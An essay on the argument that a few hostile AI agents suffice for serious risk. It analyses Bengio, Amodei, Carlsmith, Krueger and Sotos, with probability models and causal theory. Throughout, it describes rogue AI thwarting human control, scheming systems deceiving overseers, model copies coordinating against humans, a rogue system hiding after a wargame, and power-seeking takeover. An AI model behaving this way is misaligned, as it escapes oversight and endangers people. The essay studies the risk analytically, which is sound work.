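# Whether One Dangerous AI Is Enough: The Argument from a Few Harmful Agents to Serious Risk

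## The argument and what its terms mean

The argument from a few harmful agents belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence could cause harm and how to prevent it. Its proponents hold that advanced AI is a serious risk even if nearly every AI system is harmless, because one or a few dangerous systems could do enough damage by themselves if the rest of the world failed to stop them.

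Most writers put the argument in a sentence or two, in the middle of a longer case. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Many capable AI agents will exist.
2. At least one of them will probably be hostile.
3. A hostile agent will have the means to do serious harm.
4. The rest of the world will not reliably stop it.

The conclusion is that advanced AI poses a serious risk, even if most agents are harmless. "Probably" and "reliably" appear in the argument because the conclusion concerns a risk. Someone can accept all four premises without predicting a disaster, and can still think very well of the typical AI system.

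### Where the argument comes from

*FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a short version of the argument that concerns people rather than machines. A sceptic in the dialogue asks why anyone in their right mind would tell a computer to destroy humanity. Bengio replies that most people may well be compassionate, but that for major harm to occur, "it is sufficient that a few of them with violent or misguided intentions" obtain very dangerous technology. Chaos-GPT, an AI program instructed to destroy humanity, already existed, though it was a joke. Bengio grants that the AI of 2023 lacked the competence to wreak havoc, but his question is about AI five or ten years later.

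Bengio argues in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) that genocidal people have not already harmed humanity as a whole because they are somewhat rare and individuals generally lack the means. A public recipe for building a rogue AI would give them the means. They would still be rare, but one or a few would be enough to cause that harm. Bengio adds that people might also build such a system unintentionally, because of misalignment (a mismatch between what people want from an AI and what it understands and does) or because military and commercial competition favours more autonomous systems.

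The *FAQ* also contains a poll for experts, whose statements closely resemble the four premises. Bengio asks how likely it is that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford; that someone will then deliberately give it a catastrophic goal; that someone will instruct it in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned; and that existing defences will protect humanity anyway. He combines the answers in a formula for the probability of catastrophe. He puts malice and accident in separate statements, whereas the premise about hostility covers both.

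Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, make the same point about any powerful technology that many actors have access to: "it only takes one individual to cause significant devastation." They apply it to recklessness as well as malice. Suppose several research teams could each publish an AI system with biological skills, and all but one judge the danger too great. The remaining team can still publish, so the least cautious team decides for everybody.

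In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied similar reasoning to AI systems themselves in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He rejects the view that AI will inevitably seek power, which he thinks mistakes a vague conceptual argument for proof. He does find a more modest argument plausible, in which AI models develop many strange behaviours, some fraction of those are coherent and persistent, and some fraction are destructive. He reasons about human attackers in much the same way. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he thinks a biological attack is unlikely at the moment one becomes widely possible, but he adds up the danger across millions of people and a few years.

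The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument from power-seeking is similar and better known. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out in six premises: powerful agentic AI will become feasible; there will be strong incentives to build it; aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans; the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power; and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Like the argument from a few harmful agents, Carlsmith's requires only some systems to be harmful. But his requires those systems to seek power, and its conclusion is the complete disempowerment of humanity, while the four-premise argument allows hostility from any source and has a conclusion that involves a smaller harm. Thorstad, who is a sceptic, criticises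 the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. The four premises do not include this claim, since they are about at least one agent rather than a wide range.

### Agents, models and instances

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions with little step-by-step human direction. A chatbot that only answers questions is not much of an agent, but it becomes one when somebody gives it a web browser, a budget and a week to organise a conference. Bengio defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets and tries to achieve its own goals, and he notes that these may be subgoals of goals that people supplied. The system organising the conference, for example, has to work out its own subgoals, such as finding a venue, paying a deposit and getting somebody's signature.

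A *model* is one trained system, and an *instance* is one running copy of it. Amodei expects that the computing resources used to train a powerful model could later run millions of instances of it, which could work on separate tasks or together on a shared one. Ten million instances of one model therefore count as ten million agents for some purposes and as something closer to one agent for others.

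### Hostile, dangerous and harmless

A *hostile agent* would act to cause serious harm if it had the chance. The word implies no hatred or other feeling, and it applies whether the tendency comes from the agent's own goals, a fault, or a user's instruction. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) separates these sources in its discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. It uses "AGI takeover catastrophe" for a misaligned system disempowering humanity and "AGI misuse catastrophe" for a catastrophe in which an obedient system serves a malicious person. If many people have an AGI, any one of them could try to subjugate the rest. In the argument from a few harmful agents, both the misaligned system and the obedient one are hostile.

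Faults can also be stranger than these two. Amodei imagines a model that concludes it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat all other players, and another that takes a moral idea about the treatment of animals so far that it exterminates humans. He says neither is exactly power-seeking.

A *dangerous agent* is a hostile agent with enough capability and resources to cause serious harm unless someone stops it. An agent that plans serious harm but loses track of its plan after ten minutes is hostile but not dangerous. Bengio uses "superdangerous" differently, for an AI that outperforms humans at a vast array of tasks and would pose a significant threat *if* it had goals that led to catastrophe. The term describes only ability, so a superdangerous AI with good goals is still a harmless agent.

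A *harmless agent* is one that is not hostile. It may be extremely capable, and it may or may not help to stop hostile agents. Whether it helps matters a great deal, since people usually hope that good AI will defend them against bad AI. Harmless agents can also do harm together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that even capable agents, each faithful to its own user's wishes, may jointly produce disastrous results. That is a separate worry, because it requires no hostile agent.

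The phrase *rogue AI* is common in the literature, but its meaning varies. In its plainest use, it means an AI acting outside human control towards ends that harm people. David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher and professor at the University of Montreal, distinguishes it from "scheming" in *Inkhaven* (2026). He says rogue systems try to thwart human control to pursue their own objectives, while scheming systems try to deceive the humans who are supposed to be in control. An agent that faithfully carries out a terrorist's orders does neither, at least towards the terrorist. It is hostile but not rogue in the plain sense, although Bengio's broader term "potentially rogue AI" covers it if it is autonomous and could do catastrophic harm.

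### Two levels of harm

*Serious harm* is harm on the scale of mass casualties or the failure of a country's essential systems, such as its electricity or hospitals, but from which humanity can recover. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent loss of nearly all human power over the future. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly reserve "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, including a permanent dystopia as well as extinction. Other definitions cover both kinds of harm. Bengio, for example, defines a potentially rogue AI as one that could cause catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humans, which might endanger societies "and even our species".

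The distinction matters because one agent may be able to cause serious harm but lack the means to cause an existential catastrophe, even if it wants to. In 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, hoping to end the world. Hendrycks and colleagues, who cite the case, report that the attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800.

Public debate about dangerous AI often focuses on extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports a September 2026 warning from researchers at Anthropic that rogue versions of superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. A year earlier, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had argued that killing every human would not be easy. Taking control of the world would also be difficult. In the discussion of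 *The Bullseye Framework*, an essay against AI doom on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argues that to do so, a single agent would have to be better than the vast majority of other agents, human and artificial. The commenter calls this extremely unlikely because specialists have the advantage over generalists. Another replies that, given enough time, AI might surpass even the most specialised humans.

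None of these objections to claims about extinction or world control applies directly to an attack on one country's power grid. The attacker has to beat only the people and machines defending that grid, and can be worse than everyone else at other things. To conclude that one agent puts humanity's survival at risk, the argument needs stronger premises about means and defence.

### One rogue system or many copies

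"One" can mean one instance, one model or one project, and writers rarely say which they mean. One dangerous instance is a single copy that goes wrong while working for a single user, whereas one dangerous model includes all of its copies. Amodei describes a threat from the whole population of copies when he asks the reader to picture powerful AI as a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and then asks whether the country is hostile.

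A project is a company, laboratory or research team that builds or releases AI systems, such as the incautious team that publishes what the others hold back. Bengio is most concerned about a different kind of project, which finds an algorithmic improvement that gives it a system far more intelligent than any other. The people in charge of that system would have "something like dynamite in their hands".

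The choice of unit affects the premises in opposite ways. There are far more instances than models, so it is easier to believe that at least one instance will be hostile. But a whole model, with all its copies, has far more computing power than one instance, so it is easier to believe that a hostile model would have the means to do serious harm. A proponent who counts instances in the premise about hostility and whole models in the premise about means is no longer talking about the same thing in both premises.

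Krueger discusses the difference in an April 2026 blog post, *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* He writes that the classic thinking about AI risk was that a single rogue superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than any human) would mean the end of humanity. People who worry about rogue AI now talk more about "coordinated failures", in which all the copies of a model such as Anthropic's Claude turn on humans at the same moment, probably after a long period of secret planning. Krueger accepts that this could happen. But he thinks it is "basically guaranteed" that, unless humanity changes course or another disaster comes first, somebody's individual instance of a superintelligent AI will go rogue because its user told it to, because it misread a command, or because it suddenly "snaps".

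Krueger's example is an exercise in Washington about a year before the post, in which AI researchers and former officials played through a scenario based on *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. The AI in the game openly went rogue, and the players took a few months to shut down AI all over the world. By then a very intelligent system was hiding on a few computers elsewhere, and most of the players agreed that they had lost. The result reflects what the players believed, so it is weak evidence about a real contest, and Krueger says that the outcome seems to depend critically on what the rogue system is up against. He says many people argue that AIs will lie, cheat, steal or kill only about 1% of the time, as if a few rogue systems hardly mattered, and he has never seen anyone defend that assumption to his satisfaction.

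A single rogue instance may soon make copies of itself. Krueger remarks in an online discussion that if a rogue AI is already loose, people cannot prevent it from improving itself or taking over unless they track down or contain all its copies. How the failure starts still matters, because the other instances may be harmless and able to help unless a shared flaw has turned them all at once. Swarms of agents behaved badly together in incidents in 2026. In the case of a swarm of OpenAI agents, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

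In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one anonymous participant predicts a growing number of narrow agents over the next five years, each pursuing a limited goal such as profit or user engagement. In this prediction, the agents would be misaligned in many small ways and would cause real economic and social damage, but no single moment would decide whether everything is safe or lost.

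### Five quantities

The argument's strength depends on five quantities. *Number* is how many agents exist, and so how many chances there are for one to be hostile. *Correlation* is how far agents fail together because they share a model, a training method or a weakness. *Capability* matters mainly as a gap, meaning how far one agent's abilities exceed those of the people and AI systems that could oppose it. *Resources* are what an agent needs besides ability, such as computing power, money, materials and people willing to work for it. *Defence* is what the rest of the world can do to stop a hostile agent. It depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to do a given harm compared with preventing it.

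## What follows from "some are dangerous"

The argument starts from one or a few agents and ends with advanced AI as a whole. Someone who accepts that some agents are dangerous might draw any of three conclusions:

- a typical agent is dangerous;
- any given agent is probably dangerous;
- a world that contains these agents runs a serious risk.

Suppose a million agents are at work and ten of them are dangerous. The typical agent is harmless, and an agent picked at random has a one in 100,000 chance of being dangerous. Any given agent is therefore very probably harmless, unless there is evidence against that one in particular. But if each of the ten could shut down a country's hospitals, the good behaviour of the rest does not by itself keep the hospitals open. It follows that the world faces a serious risk if the premise about defence is also true, namely that nobody will reliably stop all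 ten.

Arguments about AI risk can easily shift from "some" to "most" unnoticed. *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, AI Impacts' summary of a common case for existential risk, starts from the premises that at least some superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals and that the outcomes they prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction. It then reasons about what happens if *most* superhuman systems have bad goals, which the earlier premises do not establish. AI Impacts supports this last step with two stories. In one, a single system rapidly destroys humanity, whatever the other systems are like. In the other, AI systems gradually accumulate power and resources until they control the future, and the proportion of bad systems matters a great deal. AI Impacts treats the whole argument as a quantitative question that depends on how much badly motivated AI there is,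 how much smarter it is than its opponents and how easily it can cause destruction.

### How "some" turns into "they"

Hardly anybody would say that ten bad agents in a million make the typical agent dangerous, but people do say "AI is dangerous", which leaves out the number. Philosophers and linguists call such a sentence a *generic* because it generalises about a class without words such as "all", "most" or "some". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* explains that generics carry no information about how many members of the class have the property. For example, "ravens are black" doesn't answer the question "How many ravens are black?", whereas "most" does.

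The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has studied generics that attribute something frightening to a class, which she calls "striking property generics". People readily accept them on the basis of a few cases, often just one. For example, people accept "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus", though fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it, but reject "books are paperbacks", though about 70% of books are. Saul (2017) discusses this example in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, a critical reply to Leslie.

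A shocking case does not always lead people to generalise. An office chair once exploded and killed somebody, but nobody concludes that office chairs explode. According to Leslie, people generalise when they think the members of a class share a hidden, lasting nature that makes membership a good predictor of the frightening property. They assume that even the members that have done no harm would do it "given half a chance". People think of mosquitoes and sharks this way, but not of office chairs.

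When the class is a group of people, this habit produces prejudice. Some people hear of one attack by a Muslim and come to believe that Muslims are terrorists. Leslie holds that this is false, because being a Muslim is a poor predictor of being a terrorist, and that people believe it because they wrongly assume Muslims share a nature. In one of her historical cases, a single incident set off hostility towards Algerians in France in the 1920s. The logical mistake is the same as with the million agents, but here innocent people suffer discrimination, and sometimes massacre, for what somebody else did.

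Saul agrees that people generalise from one shocking incident to a whole group, but she doubts that generics are especially to blame. A shopkeeper once told her that many Asian men are abusive to women. Because it says "many", the sentence isn't a generic, and it is true, as it would be of men from any ethnic group. It still does harm, because mentioning the men's ethnicity suggests that their ethnicity has something to do with the abuse. Leslie's own material supports Saul here. Many of the English explorers who wrote about Africa reported particular incidents and avoided broad generalisations, and their readers formed stereotypes anyway.

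So "some AI agents are dangerous" is more accurate than "AI is dangerous", but it may leave many readers with the same impression. Saul's point about relevance is more useful than a rule about wording. Someone who warns about dangerous *AI* agents, rather than dangerous agents of any kind, should explain why being an AI matters. In the four-premise argument, that explanation has to come from the premises about means and defence.

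AI differs from the human cases in one respect, because the instances of a single model do share a hidden nature. If one instance tries to sabotage its employer, it is reasonable to suspect that the others would do the same in the same circumstances. This suspicion extends to that model and perhaps its close relatives, but not to AI in general. Even within one model, the phrase "given half a chance" can be misleading. Saul remarks that a virus-free mosquito is not disposed to carry the virus given half a chance, since it first has to be exposed to it. Similarly, an obedient model that would help a terrorist can do so only if a terrorist uses it, and a million instances that work for ordinary people may never do any harm.

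### Enough, given what?

No agent could produce a disaster by itself, although the phrase "one is enough" suggests otherwise. To bring down a power grid, for example, an agent needs a connection to the control systems, a weakness in the software, and operators who notice too late.

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, offers an exact way to describe this. Suppose experts conclude that an electrical short-circuit caused a house fire. They know that the short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove might have started one instead. They also know that it was not sufficient, because the fire needed flammable material nearby and would not have spread if an efficient sprinkler had been in the right place. By calling the short-circuit the cause, they mean that it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough for the fire, and that no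 other such set was present. Mackie calls such a part an *inus condition*, from the initial letters in "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

In symbols, let P be the result, A the factor under discussion, X the other conditions that A needs, and Y all the other combinations that would produce P. Then A is an inus condition of P if

(A and X) or Y

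is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. For a national blackout, A might be an attack by a hostile agent. X would include reachable control systems, an unrepaired flaw and the absence of anyone who stops the attack in time. Y would include a severe storm, or sabotage by people with no help from AI.

Whether one agent is enough therefore depends on what X contains and how much of it is already in place. If control systems everywhere are reachable and badly defended, only the agent is missing, and "one is enough" is a fair summary. If X also includes something rare, such as a stock of a dangerous virus, that summary leaves out most of what the attack requires. Defenders can prevent that attack by removing any indispensable part of X, even if the agent remains as hostile as before, just as a working sprinkler prevents the fire despite the short-circuit.

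What people count as the cause depends on which cases they compare. Mackie's example is the question "What causes influenza?" Someone asking it may want to know what distinguishes people who catch influenza from people who do not, or why only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill. Mackie calls the range of cases under comparison the *causal field*. If we compare a world with hostile agents to a world without them, the agent is the obvious cause of the blackout. But a government that expects hostile agents to exist whatever it does should compare countries that all face them, and then the cause is more likely to be weak defence.

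When several hostile agents are at work, the harm may not depend on any one of them. The course notes *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* summarise the idea of causation in Mackie's later book, that a cause is something without which, in the circumstances, the effect would not have occurred. The notes add that this idea has trouble with overdetermination, where each of two causes would have produced the effect without the other. If two agents attack the same grid and either attack would bring it down, stopping only one of them does not prevent the blackout. A defence against agents that can each cause the harm alone therefore has to stop all of them.

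### Does the argument prove too much?

Some chemists would poison people if they could, and some drivers would drive into a crowd. If a few hostile members make a whole class a serious risk, then chemists, drivers and any other large group of people seem to be serious risks too. An argument that leads to such absurd conclusions proves too much, so it isn't reliable about AI either. AI Impacts raises a version of this objection, arguing that the case for existential risk from AI also appears to apply to human groups such as corporations, so its proponents have to explain why corporations are not an existential risk.

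The reply about drivers is that each one can do only limited harm. Cars kill more than a million people a year, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note in *AI Survival Stories*, but the deaths are spread over many separate crashes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one driver in a thousand kills one person, and that one AI agent in a million kills a thousand people. Both groups average one death per thousand members. But a country can tolerate the drivers because it can improve its roads, brakes and licensing a little after each crash, whereas the agent's thousand victims die in a single event. If the worst agent could kill ten million people, there might be no comparable chance to learn from experience.

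Making this reply means conceding that the mere presence of hostile members shows very little, and that the argument depends on how much harm one member can do. An AI agent that can do no more damage than a bad driver should be classed with bad drivers, however hostile it is. The argument also applies beyond AI, for example to a small group of chemists with the skills and materials to make nerve gas, such as those in Aum Shinrikyo, which used sarin in its Tokyo attack. That result is not absurd, and it does not condemn chemists. Governments have agreed to ban chemical weapons without banning chemistry. A serious risk from a class is a reason for precautions, but it still has to be weighed against the benefits of the class.

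Corporations are a harder case than drivers, because a large company can do far more damage than any one person. Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that human organisations are much more capable than individuals at some things, but are still constrained by human abilities and guided by human values in ways that a fully non-human corporation would not be. This helps to answer AI Impacts, because a company that plans something monstrous has to find employees who will do it and keep quiet about it. That explains why today's companies may be less dangerous than their size suggests, but it is less reassuring about a company that has replaced most of its employees with AI agents.

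### Disaster without a dangerous agent

Mackie's Y contains all the ways a result can come about without A. Several writers describe disasters from advanced AI that no agent could have caused alone, and in some of these no agent is hostile.

Carlsmith thinks the key risk is that nearly all humans permanently lose their power, whether to one AI system or to many. This is broader than the scenario that discussions of existential risk sometimes assume, in which a single misaligned agent comes to dominate the world. He likens the human position to that of chimpanzees, which have little power compared with humans even though no single person or institution rules the world.

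In Carlsmith's six-premise argument, power-seeking AI systems collectively cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, and humanity loses its power to all of them in aggregate. Deploying any one system may add very little to the danger. Over time, and across many companies and governments, the misbehaviour of many uncoordinated systems could still add up to a catastrophe that no single system caused. Carlsmith compares the incentives with those behind carbon emissions, where the polluter does not bear most of the harm.

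An argument for serious risk can assume much less about each system's abilities than the argument from a few harmful agents does, but it then has to assume that a much larger proportion of systems are misaligned. Carlsmith thinks humanity's position would be tenuous if basically all of the most capable systems sought power in misaligned ways and also drove most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth. Cappelen and colleagues describe a similar danger, which they call "supernumerosity", in which millions of AI systems, each only about as intelligent as a human, control large parts of the economy and of weapons systems. Competition between these AI systems and humans could end in humanity's destruction without any superintelligence.

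In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how people could lose control of society without any AI system misbehaving, a process known as gradual disempowerment. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) summarises it as "gradual aligned AGI takeover". Each AI system does what its user intends, but competition pushes people to rely on AI more and more, and they fail to coordinate on a limit. For example, if one bank lets AI agents decide on loans because they are faster and cheaper than its staff, its competitors have to follow or lose customers, and the regulator then needs agents to keep up with the banks. Each step makes sense to the person who takes it, but over time people hand so much power to AI systems that the institutions that run society no longer respond to human feedback or control.

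Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list other routes to catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Rapid advances in AI might cause a series of disruptions, each leaving society less able to cope with the next, until its systems collapse together. Or a country might start a war to prevent a rival from getting AGI first. Its leaders would only need to believe that AGI would let the rival dominate them.

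### Is the single villain a distraction?

A critic might conclude from these scenarios that it is a mistake to focus on a single rogue system. A shutdown button is a sensible precaution against such a system but is not much use against gradual disempowerment, where no system has gone rogue and every system has a satisfied user who would object to losing it. If governments focus on catching rogue systems, they may overlook the slow transfer of power that is happening legally and in public.

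That would be a good reason to look beyond individual harmful agents, but it does not show that there are none. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the routes rest on substantially different assumptions, so someone who rejects one route has little reason to reject the others. A person who is sure that AI systems will obey their users can dismiss takeover by misaligned AI and still worry about gradual disempowerment, or about a dictator with an obedient system. Conversely, evidence that countries can manage their growing dependence on AI would give little reason to think that nobody will build a system that attacks them. This counters the claim that one route makes the others irrelevant. It does not show how likely any route is, and listing five possible disasters can make each look better supported than it is.

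The routes can also reinforce each other. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system could control automated factories, laboratories, weapons and electrical grids more easily than ones that need human workers. A society that gradually automates all of these is creating much of X in Mackie's formula. Even if every automated system is obedient, a single hostile agent would then need less human help than it would today.

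### Must every powerful system be safe?

The argument from a few harmful agents can also be turned around, to ask what would have to go right. Cappelen and colleagues do this for existential risk. They begin with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives for the next few thousand years, at least one premise must be false, and the authors describe four main ways in which that could happen. They call these *survival stories*:

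| Survival story | Why humanity survives | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Nobody can build such a system |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful | Nobody breaks the ban successfully |
| Alignment | Extremely powerful systems have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity | No such system has that goal |
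| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that do have it | No such system gets past the overseers |

The authors treat the four stories as layers of protection, so that humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail. To estimate the probability of destruction, they multiply the chance that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of success, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. It is about 66% if each layer has a 10% chance of success, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. These figures are illustrative, and they mostly show how much the estimate depends on guesses about each layer.

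Every row of the table contains "nobody" or "no such system," which seems to mean that every powerful system must be safe. A technical plateau would easily meet this condition, because a scientific barrier would stop careful and reckless developers alike. A ban would be harder. According to the paper, it would probably need the agreement of the whole world, although each company and country would have reasons to continue development.

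Alignment, as they describe it, could be achieved by AI systems that are merely indifferent to humanity, such as systems that care only about obscure mathematics or leave to explore space. But a few indifferent systems would not be enough, because if a company's AI left for space without hurting anyone, the company would build another that it could use. And if 99% of powerful systems were indifferent or friendly and 1% wanted to destroy humanity, alignment would have failed as a survival story, and humanity's survival would depend on oversight.

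Oversight is the story that allows for a harmless majority. It assumes that some systems are misaligned, and the harmless ones could help people find them. The authors find little reassurance in this. They expect safety and danger to progress unevenly, so that new abilities sometimes appear before anyone has learned to control them. Over thousands of years, and across many systems in different places under different kinds of oversight, even small risks would accumulate. They also suggest that several misaligned agents might fail to destroy humanity because they are stuck in a stable conflict with one another. Humanity would then survive without a single safe system, though the authors think the same uneven progress makes such a balance hard to keep.

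So survival may require only that most systems be safe, provided that none of the others succeeds in destroying humanity. How demanding this is depends on the length of time and the size of the harm being considered. Cappelen and colleagues ask about thousands of years, and a defence too weak for that period might still be good enough for the next twenty years. Their standard is also more lenient than it looks, because humanity can survive an attack that kills millions of people. In one version of the cultural plateau, an AI accident frightens the world into a ban. Humanity survives, but the accident may already have been the kind of serious harm that the argument from a few harmful agents is about.

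## How the chance of at least one hostile agent grows with their number

The premise that at least one agent will probably be hostile can hold even if each agent is very unlikely to be hostile, as long as there are enough agents.

Suppose that each agent has the same probability p of being hostile, and that whether one agent is hostile has no bearing on whether another is. A given agent then has a probability of 1 − p of not being hostile. Two agents are both free of hostility with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N agents with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one of them is hostile, so the chance of at least one hostile agent is

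1 − (1 − p)^N

If each agent independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one is hostile is about 0.1% for a thousand agents, 63% for a million and 95% for three million.

A million agents, each with a one in a million chance of being hostile, contain one hostile agent on average, but a hostile agent is not certain. Some groups of a million would contain two or three, and about 37% would contain none. In general, the average number of hostile agents is N × p. While N × p is well below 1, the chance of at least one hostile agent is almost equal to it, so doubling the number of agents almost doubles the chance. Once N × p is well above 1, the chance is close to 100% and more agents hardly change it.

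Adding harmless agents does not lower the chance that at least one agent is hostile. Suppose there are three million agents, each with a one in a million chance of being hostile, and thirty million more are added that are certain to be harmless. Each newcomer multiplies the chance of having no hostile agent by 1, so the chance of at least one stays at 95%, even though the share of hostile agents falls to an eleventh of what it was. The newcomers can reduce the danger only by helping to stop a hostile agent. In practice, nobody can add agents that are certain to be harmless. If the thirty million came from the same developers and had the same one in a million chance of being hostile, it would be practically certain that at least one agent was hostile.

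Agents also don't all have the same p. Suppose careful developers make a million agents, each with a one in a million chance of being hostile, and a careless developer makes a thousand more, each with a one in a thousand chance. Each group contributes one hostile agent on average, so adding the second group raises the chance of at least one from 63% to 86%. An industry-wide average of p could easily hide the riskier group.

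Nobody knows p, the probability that a given AI agent is hostile, and a low value is hard to confirm. If p were one in a million, a tester who examined three million agents would still have about a 5% chance of finding no hostile ones. This calculation assumes the agents are independent, but copies of one model are not, since they may all be hostile or all be harmless.

### Adding time

The formula describes a single moment, but agents work for years and have new chances to do harm. The physician John Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives a version that includes time. To explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, he suggests that advanced biology may give thousands of individuals the power to end a civilisation.

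In his model, E is the number of people, groups or states that control some means of ending civilisation, and P is the probability that any one of them uses it in a given year. They act independently, and civilisation ends the first time one of them acts. The chance that it survives y years is therefore

(1 − P)^(E × y)

To find the median survival time, set this equal to one half and take logarithms:

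y = ln 0.5 ÷ (E × ln(1 − P))

For small P, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so the median is about 0.693 ÷ (E × P) years. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, gives the example of 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to end civilisation, each with a one in a million chance of doing so in any year. E × P is then 0.003, and the median is 231 years. With 30,000 biologists, it is 23 years.

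Even with a median of 231 years, there is a 5% chance that civilisation ends within the first 17 years, and a 1% chance that it ends within about three and a half. Sotos recommends planning around these earlier dates, because E or P might rise faster than anyone expects. The example also assumes that E stays at 3,000. Sotos shows that if E grows continuously at a rate r, a median of y years shrinks to ln(1 + r × y) ÷ r. Growth of 2% a year would reduce the median from 231 years to 86. The number of biologists cannot grow much faster than that for long, but the number of AI agents can. If E doubled every year, the median would be a little over seven years.

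E counts the actors able to end civilisation, and P covers every reason they might do so, including hatred, mental illness, folly and badly designed equipment. Sotos says that E can include machine intelligences, and that good defences reduce E because an actor whom others can reliably stop does not control a means of ending civilisation. The model can also be applied to serious but lesser harm, where it gives the time until the first disaster. The survivors can then try to change E and P, whereas in Sotos's model the first disaster ends the civilisation.

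Sotos's inputs are much less certain than his algebra. For a rough upper figure for E, he counted about 180,000 people who had published five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, though he notes that far fewer people engineer organisms. If each of them could end civilisation and had a one in a million chance of doing so each year, civilisation's median survival time would be under four years, and it would have only about a one in six chance of lasting a decade. Civilisation has lasted more than a decade since 2015, which is some evidence that most of those scientists lack the means, or that their chance of using it is below one in a million a year.

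### Does a superintelligence only add one to the list?

Sotos uses the example of the biologists to argue that people worry too much about superintelligence. When a superintelligence appears in a world where 3,000 people can already end civilisation, it becomes number 3,001. If it is as likely to act as each of the others, the median falls by

0.693 ÷ (N × (N + 1) × P)

years, where N is the number of people who were able to end civilisation before it arrived. For N = 3,000 this comes to 28 days, and for N = 30,000 to less than seven hours. In such a world, he argues, the first superintelligence might matter no more than one extra molecular biologist.

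Sotos anticipates the objection that a superintelligence might be far more likely to act than a biologist. He shows that an actor with k times the usual probability of acting counts as about k ordinary actors, as long as its own probability is no more than about 10% a year. A superintelligence a hundred times as likely to act as one biologist is therefore equivalent to a hundred more biologists, which he calls "hardly a newsworthy event". In a 2008 survey, researchers on existential risk put the chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100 at 5%. To be generous to the objection, Sotos assumes 5% every year, which is equivalent to 50,000 more biologists. He argues that a world with 50,000 such people is more likely, and will come sooner, than one with software that wants to kill everyone.

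That answer concerns which danger deserves attention first, but the superintelligence still has a large effect. Sotos doesn't calculate the new median, but his formula gives about 13 years instead of 231. Even the original survey figure, spread evenly over the 92 years to 2100, would shorten the median by 36 years, compared with 28 days under equal probabilities. The table repeats the calculation for different numbers of people, each with a one in a million chance a year. The first row uses Sotos's count of those who could end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

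| People able to end civilisation | Median without a superintelligence | Time lost if it is as likely to act as each person | Median if it has a 5% chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 347,000 years | 116,000 years | 13.5 years |
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 12.8 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 7 hours | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 11 minutes | 3.0 years |

A superintelligence makes little difference if it is no more likely to act than a person and many people can already do the same damage, or if those people are so numerous that civilisation has only a few years left anyway. In another of Sotos's examples, ending civilisation costs a billion dollars, and 2,755 people and families have that much. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it each year, civilisation's median survival time is 251 years. If just one of them instead had a 15% chance each year, the median would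 fall to 4.2 years. That one could be an AI just as easily as a billionaire.

Sotos also argues from what he calls a *ceiling effect*. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so if people already make disaster nearly certain, a machine can add little risk. For example, if 3,000 biologists without moral restraint create a 99% chance that civilisation ends in the next 20 years, a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point.

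The arithmetic is right, but it requires each of those biologists to have about a one in 13,000 chance of acting every year, 77 times the figure Sotos uses elsewhere. At his usual figure of one in a million, the biologists create a risk of about 6% over 20 years, so other sources could add up to 94 percentage points. A superintelligence with a 5% chance of acting each year would raise the 20-year total to 66%.

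Even where people alone bring the risk close to its maximum, that is a poor reason to ignore AI. If people and a superintelligence each created a 99% risk, removing either one would hardly change the total, because the other would remain. If that made AI unimportant, it would make the biologists unimportant too. Defenders have to deal with both, as they would with two attackers who could each bring down the same power grid.

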